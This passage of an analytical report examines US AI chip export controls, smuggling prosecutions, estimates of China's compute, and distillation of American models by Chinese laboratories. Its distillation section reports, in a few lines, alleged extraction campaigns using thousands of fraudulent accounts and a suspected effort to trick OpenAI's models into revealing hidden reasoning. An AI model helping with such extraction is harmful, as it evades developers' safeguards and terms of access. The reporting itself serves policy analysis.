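BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and told BIS to issue it. This is very unusual, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The reason is probably a quarrel over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might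 have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS may have been giving Treasury credit for the rule or shifting the blame to it, but BIS has to administer the rule either way.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal that led to Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but the House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access directly under the export-control law. The bill would give BIS stronger legal authority than the rule, which has to work through chip sales.

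Sources disagree about when the rule took effect. BIS dated its statement 15 November, and ABC News reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both date the start from publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster puts at 19 November. The law firms' account is more reliable because it follows the text of the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a 90-day grace period for companies with pending or continuing chip sales. But according to Morrison Foerster, that period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold, which would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day period.

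Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals could be challenged. A company accused over a 2025 contract could point out that BIS's published opinions had treated remote computing as outside its rules.

### The smuggling prosecutions

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, with conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user. Prosecutors say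 that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, and that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

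On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed for the first time. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove this, it will support the argument that smuggled chips may reach the military's suppliers as well as commercial laboratories. Megaspeed is not a defendant, but Commerce opened its investigation of the company in 2024.

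| Case | Value of goods prosecutors say went to China | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | About $4 million | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Three people charged; one has pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | At least $510 million | One guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges; one defendant added |
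| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million | One person charged |

The man in the California case owns a technology company near Los Angeles and faces three counts, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds the same pattern in all four cases: a front company buys the hardware, the documents name a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on.

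### How much gets through

Faisal's $974 million is a small part of the likely total. The estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies about a million chips, worth some $20 billion, so the four cases would account for about 5% of the value. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, the share would be about 15%. In an earlier, much lower estimate, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, and both depend on indirect evidence such as resale offers and unexplained sales. With such a wide range, BIS cannot easily tell whether its enforcement is improving.

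Some of the doubtful chips leave the United States without being smuggled. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips and some later leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A purchase inside the United States normally needs no export licence, so the seller may not have to ask BIS.

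BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million the year before, to police exports ranging from chips to aircraft parts. The servers in the California case alone were allegedly worth more than the bureau's 2026 budget. In 2025 it had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. More money would probably help, because more staff could visit more warehouses. However, inspectors did visit in the Super Micro case and allegedly saw replicas.

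Some members of Congress would rather have the chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, which sponsors introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, and would make sellers tell BIS about suspected diversion. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

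greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the right answer from a chip within 15 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A slow reply does not show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

Nvidia, which would have to build location checks into its chips and reassure foreign customers about them, has campaigned against mandatory kill switches and back doors. A location check doesn't have to include a way to disable the chip, but Chinese regulators cited American proposals for such checks when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. Location checks also don't prevent remote access, because if a Beijing laboratory rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

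### Why a shipment is easier to prove than an intent

To convict someone of an export crime, prosecutors must show that the goods needed a licence for their destination, that the defendant sent them or helped to send them without one, and that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning they knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner of a trade secret suffered harm or that the defendant meant to help the Chinese government.

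Much of the evidence in an export-control case comes from records. A serial number identifies the server, Nvidia's specifications give the chip's total processing performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can confirm that it issued no licence. In a trade-secret case, by contrast, the two sides can spend days arguing whether a document was secret and whether its owner protected it properly. Linwei Ding's lawyers disputed both points about Google's files.

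Prosecutors must still prove that a smuggler acted wilfully, but false papers provide most of the proof, because few people invent a customer for a sale they believe to be legal. Prosecutors don't have to show what the smuggler planned to do with the money. Secrecy helped them much less on the espionage charges against Ding, which depended on whom he meant to help. An engineer who hides copied files could be planning to help a start-up, a government or only himself.

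The advantage shrinks as the chain of resellers grows. A distributor that sold to a plausible company in Singapore can say it was deceived too, and the evidence against the next buyer may be in a country unwilling to share it. The remote-access rule will make proof harder still, because no server has to cross the Chinese border. Prosecutors would have to show what a supplier knew about a data centre's future customers and who ultimately owned them. It helps that "knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability, but a case built on that would resemble Ding's more than Sun's.

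## Whether the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

The smuggling cases show that Chinese buyers badly want Nvidia's chips, but they don't show how much the controls have set back Chinese laboratories. That depends on how far along those laboratories would be if the United States had never restricted chips.

A strong Chinese model doesn't by itself show whether the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI, because Kimi K3 might have come out earlier, or been better, if Moonshot could have bought chips freely. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from RAND, an American research organisation that considers the controls useful, adds that the controls affect a single training run much less than a whole industry.

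A shortage of chips isn't enough to show that the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion together in one year, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba would probably have far less compute than its American rivals even if it could buy any chip.

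Budgets may reflect the controls, though, since companies don't set aside money for chips they can't get. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the limited supply of AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

### How much compute China has

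Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. National totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless it makes providers identify their customers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

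Individual data centres are easier to measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units and concluded that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computers, since a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Moving fans and a plume of vapour suggested that the site was running, although one of the four buildings had not yet started. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the other three, which gave a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

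Horinger's 80,000 H100-equivalents are about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has at least one site that is probably bigger, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that may be for ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site reached 80,000 in August 2024, two years before Horinger did.

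These comparisons matter most for very large training runs, which are easier to do in one place. They are less informative about the national totals, because a country can have many medium-sized sites and its companies can rent chips abroad.

### What Chinese developers say

In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The following month, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders tempering expectations of overtaking the United States. One of them, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

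In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after demand for Kimi K3 surged. The company said requests were approaching its capacity limit and that it would use all its available compute for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). A surge can overwhelm American companies too, but they can order more Nvidia chips. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the suspension to China's wider difficulty in getting those chips.

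The most specific claim about delay also concerns Moonshot, which usually goes six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect on China's lag depends on how good the delayed models are. If each one is still about two months behind the frontier when it arrives, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, the lag then grows until the next release, so the average lag is two months plus half the time between releases. Going from six months between releases to a year would raise that average from five months to eight. If each model instead improves only as much as it would have in six months, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall another six months behind every year.

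Moonshot's figure is an expectation about a total cut-off, which hasn't happened. Chinese developers also have mixed motives for discussing compute, because admitting a shortage excuses a weaker model and helps a company ask for government support, but may frighten investors and customers. DeepSeek's statement is the most persuasive of these because it appears in a technical report and identifies a specific weakness and its cause.

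### Huawei's output

Huawei's 2026 chip output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, though critics of the controls expect Huawei to make up for the chips China can't buy. Huawei's production is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each rated for roughly seven times as much computing power. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million.

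The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. A processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. China can't yet make nearly enough HBM to go with them, so Huawei combines several sources:

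| Ascend chip | Memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic case, it would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia makes now. The companies supplying HBM by then may include Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker whose first factory project collapsed after the United States put the company on the Entity List.

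One Huawei executive was more confident, saying in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This supports the argument, made in reply to Jensen Huang, that extra customers add little to Huawei for now.

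### Evidence of substitution

Huawei's captive customers also help it by finding faults in its software. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei learns what to fix from such failures, and Epoch AI thinks this cycle could bring its software closer to Nvidia's CUDA, though it is still years behind.

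DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to TechNode (2026), it also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia if Huawei can make them. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them.

Serving is easier to move to a new chip than training, because thousands of chips have to stay in step during a training run and one fault can stop them all, whereas a fault while serving may affect only a few users. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.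 If Meituan is right, the R2 failure no longer reflects what Chinese chips can do.

The shortage has also encouraged Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the controls helped push China towards cheap, near-frontier open-weight models. By Amodei's reasoning, these efficiency gains narrow the gap only until American companies adopt the same methods.

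### How long a delay should a shortage cause?

The formula that turned Amodei's 2025 guesses into a lag, log *k* / log *g*, can also take newer figures. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute is late by

delay = ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

Epoch AI estimates that efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows about 2.8-fold a year, according to the wiki page *Compute & Hardware*. At that rate, efficiency gains would take 22 months to offset Wang's figure of seven times as much American compute. The confidence interval for the doubling time is five to 14 months, so the delay could be 14 to 39 months. The measured American lead is only three to six months, or six to nine by Wang's own estimate.

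Part of the mismatch comes from a bad assumption. The formula holds the Chinese laboratory's compute constant while it waits, but Chinese companies keep adding chips. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese compute grows equally fast, better methods and more chips together double a laboratory's effective compute every 1 / (1/8 + 1/7) = 3.7 months. If the United States has *k* times as much compute, then

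delay in months = 3.7 × log₂ *k*

| Comparison | *k* | Delay if Chinese compute stands still | Delay if it grows as fast as the largest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals (Wang) | 7 | 22 months | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 and Ulanqab | 9 | 26 months | 12 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 30 months | 14 months |

The figures in the last column are closer to what researchers observe but still too high. Chinese growth could also be slower than assumed. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will triple in size by the third quarter of 2027, which fits the assumption, but its *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger won't double by early 2028.

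To produce a lag of three to six months, the American advantage would have to be only about two or three to one. Several things could explain the difference:

- Chinese laboratories may have more compute than the totals show. The million restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues think reached China would add more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Rented chips abroad add more still.
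- Published research saves a follower from running the same experiments. Even a rival's product announcement helps, because it shows that something can be done.
- Distillation transfers some of what American companies paid to develop. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says its growing use could undercut the chip controls.
- American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers, experiments and models they don't release, so the ratio for the training of released models may be smaller than the national one. This can't explain Kimi K2 Thinking, however, since Moonshot had a hundredth of xAI's compute for the training itself.
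- Public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is, as CAISI's longer estimates suggest.

### How much of the delay comes from the controls?

Even a perfect estimate of the lag would not measure the effect of the controls, because China would have less compute than the United States without them. Only the change in the ratio counts:

delay caused by the controls = 3.7 × log₂ (*k* with controls / *k* without controls)

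If the American advantage is seven to one now and would have been 3.5 to one in a free market, the controls have set Chinese laboratories back by about four months. They have not slowed the laboratories at all if a lack of money would have left them just as far behind.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published figures that imply a much larger effect. IFP is a think tank that opposes selling China the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Washington allowed B30A sales. Under the formula, a change from four to 31 would mean a delay of 11 months. But the higher figure assumes no smuggling and counts only one year's purchases, not the chips China already has.

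China's 2026 compute shortage was partly Beijing's own choice, which further complicates the comparison. Its restrictions helped keep purchases of H200 chips very low. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many would have amounted to more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

The chip controls have most plausibly delayed the best Chinese models by a few months. The formula already predicts a longer total lag than anyone has measured, which favors its lower results. If the controls had caused a delay of much more than six months, China would be level with the United States or ahead of it without them, which is hard to believe given how much more American companies spend.

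### Training, serving and experiments

The controls probably affect final training runs least. Chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about a day and a half and that of Grok 4 in about six months. Huawei's chips would take longer because its software wastes more of their capacity. A Chinese company that gives one model priority can still train it to near the frontier, so a strong model is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

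The shortage is plain in serving users, which takes compute for as long as people use the model. Moonshot had to turn away paying customers, whose money could have bought more chips. Memory also matters more for this work. A chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and gave it slower memory, saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second.

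Open weights let other companies run Chinese models, so Chinese developers need fewer chips of their own to serve users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) describes data centres that run these models on American chips for their own customers. This spreads Chinese models without using Chinese chips, though the developers may earn little from it.

The effect on experiments is the hardest to see and may eventually be the largest. A laboratory tests new ideas on small models before committing to a large run. With a seventh of a rival's compute, it can run a seventh as many tests of the same size, and fewer still if it gives customers priority, as Lin said Alibaba did. It can copy ideas that others publish, but American companies publish less than they used to. An idea that a Chinese laboratory couldn't test in 2026 may be missing from its models in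 2027 or 2028, so current benchmarks could understate the damage.

The three kinds of work also overlap. When developers train a model on graded attempts at a task, much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as serving users. Chips that DeepSeek bought for serving could therefore be useful for this part of training.

### What each side expects in 2027

Supporters of the controls expect China to fall further behind now that the remote-access rule limits rentals. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a "commanding lead" because Washington tightens the controls and stops distillation. In the other, China is close to the frontier because Washington does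 not.

Early signs suggest the rule is having some effect. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 has fallen about 7% since the end of October. The departure of Chinese tenants would be expected to lower prices, though they can also fall for other reasons.

Huang and the Chinese experts quoted in state media expect the pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. If they are right, China should have a leading model trained mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, and its lag behind the US should stay the same or shrink. Such a model is possible, but keeping the lag from growing in 2027 will be difficult if Epoch AI is right that Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will run out before Chinese factories make much of their own. A large-scale switch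 to domestic chips is more likely after 2028.

Moonshot's next major model will be an early but weak test of the rule. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, so the next model would be due in January 2027 at the usual interval, or in July or later if the interval doubled. A January release would prove little, because Moonshot would have done most of the training before the rule took effect, and existing rentals have a grace period until February. A long delay would also be hard to interpret, because American companies are blocking distillation at the same time, and The Business Times reports that this has already helped to delay a model from Z.ai. The fairest test would compare laboratories that rented many chips abroad with those that relied on chips in China. If the rule works, the first group should slow down more.

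## How distillation works and how much it explains

The effect of blocking distillation depends on how much Chinese laboratories gained from it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

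### From a prompt to a trained student

A developer who wants to train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and can reach the teacher only over the internet, would typically work like this:

1. Write or collect prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as repairing a program.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, often several for each prompt.
3. Throw out the bad answers. Software can run code against tests or compare a mathematical result with a known solution. For essays and advice, another model usually does the grading.
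4. Fine-tune the student on what is left, which means continuing its training on this small, selected set. The student predicts each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and software adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's token more likely.

The original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, is richer. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If *P* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *Q* for the student's, the student learns by reducing

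classical loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) × log Qₜ(v)

where *t* runs over the positions in the answer and *v* over the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when *Q* equals *P*. (Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely tokens counted for more.)

A customer normally sees only yₜ, the token the teacher picked, so the student has to learn from

text-only loss = −Σₜ log Qₜ(yₜ)

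Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "therefore" 70% of the time and "so" 25% of the time. The classical method gives the student both figures. A text answer contains only the word the teacher chose, so the student needs many sampled answers to learn the proportions. Averaged over enough unfiltered answers, the two methods have the same training loss, so the student learns the same thing from text, but more slowly. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the classical method does not work through the companies' APIs, the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation.

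Distillation is good at transferring ways of working, such as how to break up a programming task or when to call a tool, because a student model can apply one pattern to many problems. It transfers facts poorly, since the student learns only those in the examples. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and impressed human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the examples did not cover. The answers also contain the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's, so the student gets little practice at recovering from its own.

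Developers particularly want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. The answer to a math competition problem may be three digits long, while the trace can run to thousands of tokens and show what the model tried and how it caught an error. The text-only loss has a term for every token, so a trace gives the student far more to learn from. OpenAI has hidden its models' full traces since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google later hid Gemini's, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably the reason.

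### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation but did not publish it. According to Lambert, OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in a memo to House lawmakers in February 2026.

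Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, was the first accusation with detailed numbers. It said three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, a Shanghai company, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

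In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI models. But he said the copies did not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

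On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published much larger figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

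| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total partly overlaps with the June figure, so the two should not be added together.

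According to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly used resellers that offer American models in countries where the developers do not sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations that intermediaries had saved. DeepSeek and Moonshot also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

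Many of these exchanges were not examples for a student model to imitate, so counting them overstates the amount of training text. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with research on model design. A laboratory may still gain as much from a good research assistant as from more examples.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases information from other companies, but it has not released the logs. It competes with every laboratory it named and favours strict chip controls, so it benefits if people believe the numbers are large. Still, Anthropic would be taking a risk if it invented details about particular companies, and China's internet regulator reportedly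 looked into the forwarding of customers' requests.

The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that the practice is common and that researchers saw little reason to hide it, but they don't show how much it contributed to the largest Chinese models.

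### Checking the September advisory

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They say DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve did not exist by then:

| Teacher models listed for DeepSeek | Public release |
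|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear; OpenAI released no models with exactly these names |

At least eight of the twelve models on the agencies' list came out after R1, and three came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied them. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. Even so, the list can't explain the original R1, which caused the alarm. It also omits o1, the obvious teacher model for a reasoning model in late 2024 and the one OpenAI seemed most worried about.

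The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among M2's teachers, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 appeared. Again, a later update could explain this.

The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot had little time to do it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later when the government restricted it, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 in July. Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but Moonshot must have built most of a model that size earlier. Anthropic reported in September that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it described was Z.ai's.

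Moonshot's list of teachers also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its permissive licence lets anyone train on its outputs, so it does not belong in a list of "restricted proprietary" capabilities. Moonshot could even use the classical distillation method, because anyone with the model's weights can see the probability it assigns to each possible next token.

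The campaigns may well be real despite these errors. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes how specific the company-level detail is, including billions of tokens that Z.ai allegedly took from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies may also have secret evidence. But they justify calling distillation the core by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows how much the companies wanted outputs from American models, not how much those outputs contributed to their own models' ability.

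The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, though DeepSeek's own report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the outputs may have cost very little. If each of the 150,000 exchanges reported in February produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be $22,500 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's output price of $15 per million tokens. The larger saving is the research DeepSeek would have needed to produce equally good examples itself.

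### How a small amount of data can matter

The reported exchanges look tiny next to the data that goes into a large model. The number of tokens is

tokens = exchanges × tokens per exchange

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together in February. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests something closer to 1,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so the comparison looks like this:

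| DeepSeek's reported exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Share of V3's pre-training data | Compared with R1's fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (February 2026 report) | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.001% to 0.01% | About a fifth as many |
| 12.1 million (July 2026) | 12.1 billion | 121 billion | 0.08% to 0.8% | 15 times as many |

The table compares only sizes, because the July exchanges came far too late to train either model. Pre-training, the long first stage, gives a model most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning shapes how the model uses it. DeepSeek's July exchanges would be a tiny share of the pre-training data, but they could fill a fine-tuning set many times over.

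Lambert judged in February that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He took MiniMax and Moonshot more seriously because their data could be many times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. He assessed DeepSeek before the July figures came out, which are about 80 times larger.

Under Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of V3's pre-training set. That is implausibly large for fine-tuning, so either the typical exchange was much shorter or Alibaba used most of the exchanges for something else.

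### What experiments have measured

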